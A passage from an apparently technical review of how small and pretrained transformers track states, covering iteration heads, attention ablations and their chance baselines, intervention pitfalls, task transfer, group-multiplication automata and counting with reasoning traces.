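| s_3 | position 3 | position 4 | previous token, x_3 |
| s_4 | position 4 | position 4 | current token, x_4 |

With 32 inputs, the second head has 16 targets instead of 32, which makes the subtraction coarser and easier to learn, but the model also has to work out whether t is odd or even to choose between the two tokens. This circuit still finds every input, but the second head's peakiness score is only 50% because it attends to the "wrong" position for odd t. A low score can therefore mean either that the model fails to fetch inputs or that it fetches them in another way.

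Larger models can also split one head's role between several heads. In a model with three blocks and two heads per block, Cabannes and colleagues found the diagonal line split between a head in the second block and a head in the third. If two heads each handled half of the steps, both would score 50% even though together they covered every step. The researchers recognised the pattern because they already knew the two-block circuit. In a model with hundreds of heads, a circuit spread out like this would be much harder to spot, and chance lookalikes would be easier to find.

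Parity models learned other circuits more often than polynomial models did. Cabannes and colleagues suspect this is because parity has many solutions, each pulling the weights in a different direction, which makes training slower and less predictable. Methods that only count don't work for the polynomial task.

### Position subtraction in small dimensions

When the number of dimensions is small, the first head still attends to the EoI, but the second does not reliably attend to x_t. This fits the fact that the first head always attends to the same token, so one fixed query is enough, while the second needs a different query for each t. Many pairs of positions also correspond to the same t. To fetch x_3, for example, the model has to turn the positions 5 and 7, 6 and 8, or 30 and 32 into a query that matches only position 3.

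With many dimensions, a model can tell positions apart fairly easily. Random vectors in 128 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model can treat each position as a separate item and learn the combinations more or less one by one. In 16 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.25, and a query for position 3 also partly matches several others. The vectors then need a more orderly arrangement, such as a circle on which subtracting one position from another becomes a rotation.

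Cabannes and colleagues had expected the model to find such an arrangement when they made the position vectors small, perhaps through grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. In one series of experiments, they kept the token vectors at 32 dimensions and varied the position vectors from 2 to 32. With very few position dimensions, the parity models didn't learn the iteration head. Training the position vectors or freezing them at the start made little difference, which they attribute to the model having more parameters than it needs.

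These failures seem to come from training rather than limited model capacity. Given sufficient precision, the hand-built circuit with a single number per position needs only two-dimensional queries and keys to match t exactly. Cabannes and colleagues limit the claim to their own optimization choices. A different learning rate or a longer run might produce the orderly solution.

### What attention maps cannot establish

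An attention map shows which positions a head reads from, but not what information it takes from them or whether later components use it. For example, a vertical line at the EoI token may appear because the head retrieves that token's position, as the first head in the iteration head does. The same line may appear when a head contributes nothing useful, since its attention weight must still go somewhere and a distinctive token that is always present would be a natural place. Cabannes and colleagues therefore also cut individual attention links to see whether accuracy fell.

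The attention map doesn't show the MLPs. The position subtraction is inferred from the second head, which could hardly attend to the right input at every length without some equivalent calculation. The map also doesn't show how the network performs this calculation, or how much of it happens in the MLP rather than in the query and key weights.

Models that compute the same function can also have very different attention maps. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) gives two constructions for computing the parity of k secret bits out of d, both with a single attention layer. In one, attention concentrates on the secret bits and a two-layer MLP computes their parity. In the other, attention gives every bit the same weight, 1/d, and a three-layer MLP identifies the secret bits. A diffuse attention map therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the relevant tokens,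 since the model may select them after the attention layer.

Liang and Pan checked the obvious reading of an attention map with two other tests, and both confirmed it. On problems with two updates, several heads at the answer position attended to the last input, x_3, which suggested that the model copies it there directly. Using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a value from hidden activations, they could read x_3 at the answer position but not in the six fed-back vectors. They then gave the model a wrong x_3 and restored activations from a correct run. Restoring them at the answer position after the second block always repaired the answer, but restoring them in the fed-back vectors never did.

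They could decode the intermediate state s_2 from all six vectors. But after they corrupted x_2, restoring the activations in the first two vectors repaired most answers, while restoring them in the later ones repaired none. A map showing attention to one of these later positions could therefore lead readers to assume, wrongly, that the model depended on the state stored there.

For most cells in their grids, Cabannes and colleagues trained a single model with that cell's dimension and maximum length, always using the same random seed. They suggest judging the randomness from how uneven the plots look, but this gives only a rough idea of the noise because neighbouring cells also differ in their settings. The large regions where one kind of model does better are probably real, but an isolated good or bad cell means little. Their 100 runs on parity, with inputs of up to 16 bits, give a better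 measure of the noise, and the second head's peakiness score varied widely among them. Two parity models with identical settings can therefore end up with quite different attention maps.

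## Interventions and transfer in small trained models

Researchers test whether a model needs what its attention heads fetch by changing part of the network and checking whether the model's answers change. A keep-only test removes everything outside the proposed circuit, and if the model still works, the circuit is enough for the task. A removal test cuts only part of the circuit, and if the model then fails, it needed that part. The results can differ when, for example, two heads both fetch the next input. Either head is enough, so the model still works when only one of them is removed.

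### Cutting attention links

Cabannes and colleagues ran both tests on the iteration head by editing the attention weights. In the parity example 1, 0, 1, 1, the model writes s_3 from position 7. The circuit requires that position to attend to the EoI at position 5 in the first block and to x_3 at position 3 in the second.

| Test | Change to the attention weights | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
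| Keep-only | Set all links outside the circuit to zero | Still perfect |
| Removal, first head | Set the link to the EoI to zero | Near random |
| Removal, second head | Set the link to position t to zero | Near random |

With a 29-bit input, each head has 1,305 links from the positions where the model writes a state, and the keep-only test leaves 29 of them. If the model had one head per block, as in the standard setup, information could move between positions only through these remaining links. The test also cuts every link to earlier states. The model must therefore get the previous state from the residual stream rather than through attention as the survey by Pan and colleagues describes.

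This cut removes little, because a trained iteration head already puts nearly all its attention on those 29 links. Pruning can do more damage in other trained models. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, report that keeping only a fixed number of the strongest links per position breaks a trained language model. The damage was milder in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). Working with a two-layer transformer, the researchers replaced the vector on one connection at a time with its average and traced a circuit from the effects. With minor alterations, models restricted to such circuits kept much but not all of their performance.

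Cabannes and colleagues describe their interventions in two sentences. They give no figures and don't name the task. They also don't say whether they rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1 after a cut, which affects how to interpret the failures.

### What "near random" should mean

A model that has lost x_t still has the previous state, so the chance level is not simply one divided by the number of states. The calculations below come from the task definitions, not from the paper, and assume all inputs are equally likely.

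For parity and copying, the two possible inputs lead to different states, so the best guess of the next state without the input is right half the time. For the polynomial rule sx + 1 modulo 11, a guess is right 1/11 of the time if s is not 0, because the eleven inputs lead to eleven different states. If s is 0, the next state is always 1, so the model doesn't need the input.

Let p be the long-run share of states that are 0. A 0 can follow only a nonzero state, and does so 1/11 of the time:

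p = (1 - p)/11, so p = 1/12

The best possible accuracy without the input is then

1/12 × 1 + 11/12 × 1/11 = 1/6

or about 17%, nearly twice 1/11. A model can reach this level by writing 1 at every step, since 1 is the most common state.

The first few steps differ because every sequence starts from s_0 = 0:

| State to write | Parity | Polynomial task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s_1 | 50% | 100% |
| s_2 | 50% | 9.1% |
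| s_3 | 50% | 17.4% |
| s_4 | 50% | 16.6% |
| Long run | 50% | 16.7% |

The polynomial average is about 21% over all the states in inputs of 1 to 32 tokens, with every length equally common, so a model could score more than twice 1/11 without using any input. These figures are per state. If a sequence counts as correct only when every state is right, the chance of guessing a 32-bit parity sequence is about one in four billion.

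Cutting the link to the EoI leaves slightly more information, because the model still has its current position. At position 7, the next input token can only be x_3, x_2 or x_1, for inputs of four, five or six tokens respectively. A model that made one fixed guess per position could pick the right token in 63 of the 528 combinations of input length and step. On parity, that would raise accuracy to about 56%, so a result slightly above 50% would not be evidence against the circuit.

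### Unnatural activations

Cutting a link also gives later components a vector that they may never have received in training. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so a trained head always returns a weighted average of values. If researchers set the EoI weight to zero without rescaling the others, the first head returns a vector near zero. If they rescale, it returns a mixture of values from other positions. In either case, the model may fail because it lacks the position of the EoI, or because the first MLP produces the wrong output when given an unfamiliar vector.

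Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce activations that don't occur naturally. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r centered at the origin. Taking one coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the other from (0, r) can give (r, r), which is outside the circle. They found that three common intervention methods shift activations away from natural ones. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways that the model never uses on natural inputs, and these can even produce the expected answer.

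Such false successes are hard to detect. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. Liu and Chen scored each detection method by how often it ranked a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, where chance is 50%. On a task with "he" and "she", two measures of distance from natural activations scored 21–46%, because the false successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

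Liu and Chen got better results by repeating each intervention while holding every later neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer. If the answer depended on unusual activity, much of the evidence for it disappeared. This method scored 82–100% when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. But when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to 39–70% on the three larger models.

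False successes were especially common when the intervention had been trained to produce the expected answer. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of the successes from trained interventions came mainly from planted pathways when those pathways pushed neurons out of range. Cabannes and colleagues derived their ideal attention maps from the theoretical circuit instead of searching for maps that worked, so their keep-only result is less likely to be a false success.

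Replacing the information would be a more informative test than deleting it. In the example at position 7, researchers could replace the first head's output with its output on a five-token input, where the EoI is at position 6. The subtraction then gives 7 - 6 + 1 = 2, so the second head should fetch x_2 = 0 instead of x_3 = 1, and the model should write 1 instead of 0. The first MLP would still receive a pair of positions that occurs in normal use, since a five-token input also has a state at position 7. This specific mistake would be evidence for position subtraction itself, whereas a fall to near-random performance shows only that the deletion disrupted the computation. Cabannes and colleagues report no such test.

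Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat removal and replacement as different strengths of one intervention. If a is the original activation and a' is its value on a matched input with the opposite answer, they set the activation to

(a + a')/2 + λ(a - a')/2

At λ = 1 nothing changes, at λ = 0 the activation no longer favours either answer, and at λ = -1 it takes the opposite value. They argue that the usual methods, such as setting an activation to zero or to its average, correspond to some value of λ that the researcher doesn't control.

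Parity shows why the strength matters. Suppose researchers apply this scale to what the second head fetches, with the opposite bit as the matched input. At λ = 0, accuracy should fall to chance, about 50%. At λ = -1, the model should write the wrong state every time, so accuracy should be 0%. The result at λ = -1 is more informative because a broken model could easily score 50% but is very unlikely to score 0% by accident.

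The replacement value also affects which components appear to matter. When Draye and colleagues looked for circuits in language models, they tried both zero and average values for the components outside the circuit and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit.

### Backup routes and general damage

Removal tests can also make an important component look unimportant, because other components make up for its loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model write "Mary". The logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and removing all three heads reduces this gap by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads together with these backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

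To find backups, Gong and colleagues removed each candidate head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and looked for heads whose removal had a larger effect when the main heads were gone. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. As a control, they selected from 5,000 random sets of three heads the 16 sets that best matched the main heads in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing these sets instead of the main heads did not reveal the backups, and the score fell to 40%.

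Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that many such components already oppose the main component in the intact model, and that removing the main component ends this opposition. They varied λ in four language models that judged whether statements were true. For 68 of the 81 components they tested, the contribution to the answer changed roughly linearly as the main signal weakened, with no sudden onset. Most of these components opposed the main signal, as did seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name circuit.

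Either way, a backup makes a component look less important, so backups can't explain why the iteration head models fell to near-random accuracy. They could matter more in larger models, such as the three-block model in which two heads shared the diagonal line. Alternative circuits can also make a component look less important. Some two-block models fetch inputs from even positions only. Cutting their attention to position t would affect only the even steps, so with correct previous states, parity accuracy should fall only to about 75%. Researchers therefore need to use the model's own attention map to choose which links to cut.

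A sharp drop, on the other hand, may reflect general damage. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) controls for this by comparing the removal of a circuit with the removal of matched random heads. The table shows accuracy on an artificial induction task before and after removing eight or nine heads that attend to the previous token:

| Model | Intact | Circuit removed | Random heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
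| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

In Pythia and OLMo, only removing the circuit hurts performance. In OLMoE, removing random heads causes most of the drop that removing the circuit does, so the result is much weaker evidence about the circuit. Accuracies with all heads intact are also very low, which leaves little room for a drop. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses similar controls in larger models, with random heads and random vectors of matching size.

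The keep-only test is a partial control for the iteration head, since the model still works when all the other links are removed. But those links carried hardly any attention, so a fairer comparison would redirect the second head to a different input, which moves the same amount of attention without removing any.

### Keeping the routing and changing the rule

The hand-built circuit uses the same attention for every task and applies the rule F only in the second MLP. Cabannes and colleagues tested this separation by training a model on copying and then fine-tuning only the second MLP on parity, leaving the attention heads and the first MLP unchanged. Accuracy on parity reached 100% in fewer than 20 epochs.

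Copying never uses the previous state, but the fine-tuned MLP could still read it from the residual stream, which is good evidence that the routing doesn't depend on the task.

However, the change of rule is small, since copying and parity differ in only two of the eight entries in the hand-built circuit's lookup table. When the current token is 1, copying writes the fetched bit and parity writes its opposite. The polynomial task would be a harder test because it needs a much larger table.

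Cabannes and colleagues conclude that the second MLP computes the successor function. Their experiment shows that this MLP can learn parity from the information it receives, but not that it previously computed the rule for copying. A copying model could send the fetched token straight to the output through the second head's value and output matrices, with the MLP contributing almost nothing. In more general settings, Cabannes and colleagues found that the second MLP computes the successor function jointly with these two matrices and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into token scores. A comparison with random weights in the frozen parts would show how much the trained routing contributes, but they do not report one.

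### From the polynomial task to parity

Training on one task can also make another easier to learn. Cabannes and colleagues trained models on the polynomial task for 200 epochs, then reset the running averages that Adam uses to adjust its steps and switched to parity, with all the weights free to change. They used inputs of up to 16 tokens, with 512 sequences per length, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

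| Training | Epochs on the polynomial task | Epochs on parity | Weight updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity only | 0 | about 1,000 | about 32,000 |
| Polynomial task first | 200 | under 30 | under 7,400 |

The update counts assume the standard batch size of 256. An epoch has the same number of sequences in both tasks, so there is still a saving after counting the time spent on the polynomial task. Cabannes and colleagues give a less precise total of under 300 epochs.

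They attribute the result to the iteration head. After 200 epochs on the polynomial task, the second head's peakiness score shows that this circuit has formed, and training on parity can then reuse it. The model also starts close to one of parity's many solutions, which reduces the competition between them.

The timing fits this explanation, but the polynomial task also trains the position vectors and may bring the weights to a more suitable size, and either could help with parity. Cabannes and colleagues don't report a comparison with pretraining that teaches the same format without producing an iteration head. They also don't transfer the attention weights alone or remove the iteration head before the switch.

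The training and test sets also overlap more than in the main experiments, because the inputs are shorter. If Cabannes and colleagues drew both sets at random as described, about 58% of the parity test inputs also appear in training. The overlap is the same for both ways of training, so it doesn't explain the difference in speed.

Cabannes and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics in the training data of language models might similarly produce reasoning circuits that other tasks can reuse. Their conference slides, *Iteration Heads* (2024), say that the transfer result "might help explain" why adding code helps. They did not train their models on code, mathematical text or ordinary language.

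Later experiments test a related idea with some of the missing controls. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pretrained two-layer models on sequences generated by simple rules and then trained them on other tasks. One model first learned to repeat its input and then had to look up the value for a given key. Its accuracy was 18.8% when it kept all its pretrained weights, but 99.0% when it kept only the attention weights and the rest were reinitialized. The pretrained attention weights were useful for the new task, while the pretrained MLPs apparently interfered. For addition with the digits in reverse order, however, keeping only the MLPs worked better than keeping only the attention weights.

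In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested simpler explanations for the benefit of pretraining. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the tokens within the pretraining sequences. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer also caused a large drop in accuracy, so the size of the weights alone can't explain the benefit. Training models to have sharper attention in general didn't help either, which suggests that the particular positions a head attends to matter.

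They also pretrained larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on rule-based sequences before the usual data. These models needed 55% as much ordinary text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematical text to reach the same loss. The pretrained attention layers mattered most for code, and the MLPs for ordinary language. These results make it more plausible that circuits learned on simple tasks are useful for other tasks. But these experiments tested transfer from artificial tasks to code and text, whereas Cabannes and colleagues suggest that models first form the circuits by training on code and mathematics.

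## Models trained on group multiplication

Unlike copying, parity and the polynomial task, multiplication in the group A5 requires written states on long inputs, if TC0 and NC1 are different classes. Each input is a rearrangement of five balls, and the state is the row that results from all the rearrangements so far. Starting from ABCDE:

| Step | Input | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | rotate places 1, 2 and 3 to the right | CABDE |
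| 2 | rotate places 3, 4 and 5 to the right | CAEBD |
| 3 | swap places 1 and 2, and swap places 3 and 4 | ACBED |

The order of the moves matters, since swapping the first two would make the row after step 2 EABCD. Each row also corresponds to the single move that produces it from ABCDE, so the same 60 symbols can serve as both inputs and states. The successor function is then a multiplication table with 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries.

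In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models on A5 and two solvable groups of the same size, Z60 (addition modulo 60) and A4 × Z5. In A4 × Z5, the state has two separate parts: a row of four balls (with 12 even rearrangements) and a counter modulo 5.

### Written states and other kinds of memory

Zhang and colleagues first compared several architectures, each with one layer and 512 dimensions. They trained each on a million sequences of a given length, for up to 500 epochs, and tried lengths up to 100. A sequence counted as correct only if every state was right.

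The ordinary transformer, which had to label every input with its state in one pass, failed on long sequences. A version with pause tokens, which give the model extra passes but don't hold written states, also failed. A looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, and a recurrent transformer stayed accurate on longer sequences, but their accuracy eventually fell too. Only the transformer with written states and the LSTM learned all three groups at every length. An LSTM is an older type of network that carries a hidden state from one token to the next.

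All the models were trained with the correct state at every step as a target, so extra supervision doesn't explain the advantage of written states. But the models being compared have the same number of layers, not the same amount of computation. A one-layer model that writes 100 states runs its layer at least 100 times in sequence, while the ordinary transformer runs it once.

One block was enough here, probably because each run used a single length, so the model didn't have to locate the end of the input.

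### Mixing inputs that never occurred together

A model could also learn patterns in the inputs instead of the update rule. To test this, Zhang and colleagues divided the elements of each group into subsets. For A5, these were the 20 rotations of three balls, the 24 rotations of five balls, and the remaining 16 elements. Each training sequence drew its inputs from one subset, while test sequences mixed inputs from all the subsets.

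The description doesn't specify whether training covered every subset or only one. If it covered only one, perfect results would be hard to explain, since the model would have to apply moves whose effects it had never seen. The paper also says that training included all possible state transitions, which is consistent with training on every subset.

The transformer that wrote out its states was perfect on mixed sequences in all three groups, and the LSTM failed. Under the first interpretation, each step of a mixed sequence still combines a familiar input with a familiar state, as in parity strings with an unusual number of 1s.

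The LSTM's failure is harder to interpret because it labelled the inputs instead of generating the states. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this difference matters because written states bring elements from every subset into each sequence. They report in their preprint that an LSTM set up to generate the states did not learn the task at all.

### Finding the components that matter

For the internal analysis, Zhang and colleagues trained a larger model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks, 12 heads per block and 768 dimensions. Each input had 2 to 20 elements followed by a colon, which served as the EoI token. They then used activation patching, which replaces one component's output with its output on another prompt.

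Suppose the model has read ten inputs and written four states. The correct next state is s_5, and on the second prompt it is a different state, s'_5. Let P be a probability before the replacement and P* the probability after it. Zhang and colleagues define the effect as

½ × [ (P*(s'_5) - P(s'_5)) / P(s'_5) + (P(s_5) - P*(s_5)) / P*(s_5) ]

If the replacement lowers the probability of s_5 from 0.98 to 0.49 and raises that of s'_5 from 0.001 to 0.005, the two terms are 1 and 4, and the effect is 2.5. Both terms measure relative changes, so a large effect doesn't always mean a different answer. In this example, s'_5 is still very unlikely. Halving the probability of s_5 contributes only 0.5 to the effect, which would hardly be visible in the published heat map, where the colours run from -10 to 10.

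At every step, MLP0 (the MLP in the first block) had a large effect at the position of the next input, x_5. So did the MLPs in the last few blocks at the final position, where the model predicts s_5. Individual attention heads had little effect.

MLP0 appears to turn the input token into a form that later components can use. The late MLPs then raise the logit of the correct state. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into token scores as if it were the final one. The last three MLPs produced most of the increase, and the final one, MLP11, produced 72% of the total increase on average.

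### Neurons for each state

The multiplication table has 3,600 pairs of input and previous state, and 60 of them lead to any given new state. Zhang and colleagues asked whether individual neurons in the late MLPs correspond to these sets. For every pair, they multiplied the neuron's activation by the logit it gives to the correct new state. They took the 60 pairs with the highest products and compared them with the 60 pairs that lead to each state. If at least 12 matched, they assigned the neuron to that state.

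| MLP | Neurons assigned to a state |
| --- | --- |
| MLP9 | 38.7% |
| MLP10 | 79.6% |
| MLP11 | 90.0% |

The threshold of 12 matches out of 60 is low but well above chance. A random set of 60 pairs would share one pair on average with any given state's set, and about four with the set of the best-matching state among the 60. About 15.5% of the neurons in MLP11 matched a state perfectly.

The assignment alone doesn't prove that these neurons respond selectively, because the product already includes the logit of the correct state. A neuron that was equally active on all 3,600 pairs, but raised one state's logit more than any other, would match that state perfectly.

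A second measurement mostly removes this doubt. Among the neurons in MLP11 that were most active on a prompt, 79.7% were assigned to the correct new state. The share would be about 1.7% if activation were unselective and the neurons were spread evenly over the states. However, the most active neurons made up only 25.3% of those assigned to the state. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model uses partly different neurons for the same state at different steps.

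### Compression and distinction

A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them, like the scheme with s_t and F. A model that implements one should treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state, and differently if they don't. Zhang and colleagues measure this by comparing the sets of neurons that are active on two prompts, A and B:

compression = (neurons active on both) / (neurons active on at least one)

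distinction = 1 - (neurons active on both) / (neurons active on at least one)

They use compression when A and B lead to the same state and distinction when they lead to different ones, so 1 is ideal in either case. Here is an invented example for parity:

| Prompt | Next input | Previous state | New state | Active neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
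| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

A and B share three of five neurons, so their compression is 0.6. B and C share one of seven, so their distinction is about 0.86. A and C share none, so their distinction is 1.

The average score was 0.991 on A5, 0.992 on A4 × Z5, and 0.997 on Z60. A model with the architecture of GPT-2 large gave similar results on A5.

An average over all pairs of prompts would be weak evidence of compression, because only 1.6% of pairs among the 3,600 combinations of input and previous state lead to the same new state. If distinction were perfect, a compression score of only about 0.45 would be enough to give an overall average of 0.991. The heat maps are better evidence, since Zhang and colleagues describe the scores there as close to 1 for every pair.

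They conclude that the model contains a finite-state automaton. The late MLPs seem to hold its transition table, but the generated tokens carry its state from one forward pass to the next, so the automaton is not entirely inside the network.

### Why single heads seem unimportant

The patching results imply that attention is essential, even though the attention heads had only a weak effect. Changing MLP0's output at the position of x_5 changes the prediction at the position of s_4, which can happen only through attention. This is consistent with the experiment by Cabannes and colleagues, in which cutting one attention link brought accuracy down to near random.

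Zhang and colleagues saw this transfer directly. In their attention maps, certain heads at the position of the last written state attend to the next input at every step. The preprint also includes a masking experiment that is not in the published version. With attention intact, a probe at the final position identified the next input with more than 90% accuracy in the middle and later layers, except the last one. When the researchers blocked attention from that position to the next input, the probe's accuracy fell to almost zero.

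The three interventions change different things:

| Experiment | What changes | What takes its place | What the researchers measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting links, Cabannes and colleagues | one link, in a model with one head per block | zero | accuracy of the written states |
| Patching heads, Zhang and colleagues | one of 144 heads | its output on another prompt | relative change in two probabilities |
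| Masking, Zhang and colleagues | attention from the last state to the next input | no attention to that input | whether a probe can read the input |

Patching one head plausibly changes little because several heads carry the same input, whereas a model with one head per block has no such backup within the block. Changing MLP0's output at the input's position, by contrast, affects what every later head reads there. This explanation is an inference, since neither research group tested it by patching several heads at once. In a different setting, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that removing many selected heads together harms next-item prediction more than removing random heads from the same layers.

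The effect measure may also make heads look less important because it tracks only the probabilities of the two prompts' correct answers. Suppose the task is addition modulo 60, and the first prompt has a previous state of 10 and an input of 7, while the second has 30 and 20. The correct answers are 17 and 50. Replacing everything that attention brings from the input would give 10 + 20 = 30, because the final position still holds the 10, and the measure would miss the rise in the probability of 30. Replacing the output of a late MLP can move the model directly toward 50, which the measure counts in full.

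This can't be the main explanation, though. If patching one head lowered the probability of 17 from 0.98 to 0.01, the second term alone would be 97. Patching MLP0 at the input's position also points the model to 30 rather than 50, yet it has a large effect.

Other heads attend to the colon. Zhang and colleagues think that the colon collects information about all the inputs, which later positions then read. In the preprint, they suggest that the heads attending directly to x_5 help the model pick the right input out of this mixture. Alternatively, since the inputs vary in length, the model may attend to the colon to locate where they end, as the first head of an iteration head does. They don't test this possibility, which would explain why later positions attend to the colon, but not why the colon attends to the inputs.

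### Skipped states

Real reasoning text often leaves out steps. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues omitted intermediate states from the training data at random, always keeping the last one. After this training, when the model had just written s_4, probes at that position could decode s_5, s_6 and s_7. The model had learned to make up to three updates in one pass.

When states are skipped, the model could compute them one after another in successive layers, or it could combine several inputs in a single layer. It seems to use the first method for short gaps. According to the preprint, the later states became readable only in higher layers, and when the researchers suppressed s_5, the probe for s_6 fell almost to zero.

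### Wrong states

Zhang and colleagues also put errors into the written states. Errors in any state before the last one made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model uses only the previous state and the next input. This result also agrees with the finding that a small iteration-head model works without links to earlier states.

When the last written state was wrong, accuracy fell to 0.017, or about 1 in 60. The model may still have been applying the update rule correctly, because a correct update of a wrong state counts as an error. Suppose the true total is 10, the written total is 11 and the next input is 7. A model that follows the text writes 18 instead of 17. In a group, applying the same input to two different states always gives two different results, so such a model never returns to the correct state.

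After training on sequences with errors of this kind, the model gave the correct next state with an accuracy of 0.896. It could do so because the position before the wrong token had already computed the correct state when predicting the next token. In the example, that position's hidden activations still contain the 10, even though the next token is 11.

A masking test supports this explanation. Probes could read the correct next state from the final layer with an accuracy of 0.943. Blocking attention to the preceding position in that layer reduced the accuracy to nearly zero. In a model trained without errors, the same mask made little difference.

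This repair probably has limits. The correct state has to be ready before the final block, where only one MLP remains to apply the next input. The preceding position must also have started from a correct state or repaired a wrong one. A long run of wrong tokens would therefore be much harder to correct than a single one.

### Longer inputs

The models in the architecture comparison handled sequences of 100 inputs after training at that length. The transformer did badly on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained on lengths up to 20 and removed the position encoding, because neither absolute nor relative encodings had any noticeable success on longer inputs.

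| Length | Transformer with written states | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.983 | 1 |
| 22 | 0.868 | 1 |
| 23 | 0.527 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.088 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 |

If these scores count whole sequences, as in the earlier comparison, the error rate per update is lower than the error rate per sequence. If errors were independent and equally likely at every update, a score of 0.527 at length 23 would mean that about 97% of the updates were right. But the errors don't seem to be spread evenly. On inputs of length 30, the most active neurons in MLP11 matched the correct state much less often once the model had written more states than the maximum in training.

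On inputs only slightly longer than those in training, this match improved again over the last few steps. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that activating the right neurons may not be the main obstacle. The obstacle could instead be fetching the right input, which would fit the theory that attention spreads out on longer problems. The neuron measurements can't distinguish between these explanations, because a late MLP that receives the wrong input also activates the wrong neurons.

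### How often the state has to appear

In most of these experiments, the training data contained the full state after every input. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, studied what happens when the state appears less often and only in part. They turned permutations into Python sessions in which commands shuffle variables and occasional print statements reveal some of the values. A short session with three variables might look like this:

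```
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
print(b)
3
```

The model has to track both swaps to predict the 3. The prints never show the whole state, because if they did, the model could ignore the earlier commands. Five variables have 120 possible arrangements, and printing one variable still leaves 24.

Siems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small pretrained language model, on sessions with 64 commands and five variables. They varied how often the prints appeared, from every command to every fourth command. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy dropped quickly as the prints became rarer. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model didn't learn the task.

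The paper's experimental section says transformers need dense information about the state, while its conclusion says they fail even when that information is dense. Both statements hold if the first refers to swaps and the second to full permutations.

They also trained an 18-layer transformer from scratch on full permutations. Training had four stages of 15,000 sessions each. The sessions grew from 8 commands, with a print after every command, to 64 commands, with a print after every eighth. The transformer didn't learn to track the variables. A version of DeltaNet, a recurrent network that carries a matrix from token to token, learned the task from the same data and also handled longer sessions.

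The transformer had far fewer examples and less information about the state than the models in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The results therefore don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the spacing of the prints and how much from their showing only part of the state. The failure probably lies in training rather than depth. Combining neighbouring permutations in pairs takes six rounds for 64 commands, so 18 layers should in principle be enough.

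## Evidence from pretrained language models

The models in the earlier experiments learned one narrow task, usually from data that spelled out the task's states. A pretrained language model learns from many kinds of text, and its reasoning varies in wording and length, so researchers need a task in which they can still tell which step the model has reached. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, by Shan, Hu and colleagues, uses counting. They insert short records, such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86", into a long passage of essays and ask the model how many records there are.

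The state s_t is the number of records found so far, and F adds 1. This update is trivial, so the hard part is finding every record exactly once. In principle, a transformer can count in a single pass, so any benefit from writing tokens must come from how these models work in practice, not from the TC0 limit.

### Accuracy with and without a trace

Shan and colleagues compared direct answers with answers that follow a written reasoning trace. They tested ten models that can answer either way and two pairs of models with a separate version for each, drawn from five families in total. They used counts from 1 to 20, passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and 30 passages per condition, which gave 80,640 answers.

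The trace raised average accuracy in all 12 cases, by 28 to 63 percentage points. These are six of them, including the largest and smallest gains:

| Model | Direct answer | With trace | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.5% | 98.6% | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3% | 96.5% | 51.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 29.2% | 79.4% | 50.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.8% | 98.8% | 44.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 3-4B | 28.4% | 59.8% | 31.4 |
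| Ministral-3-8B pair | 50.1% | 78.1% | 28.0 |

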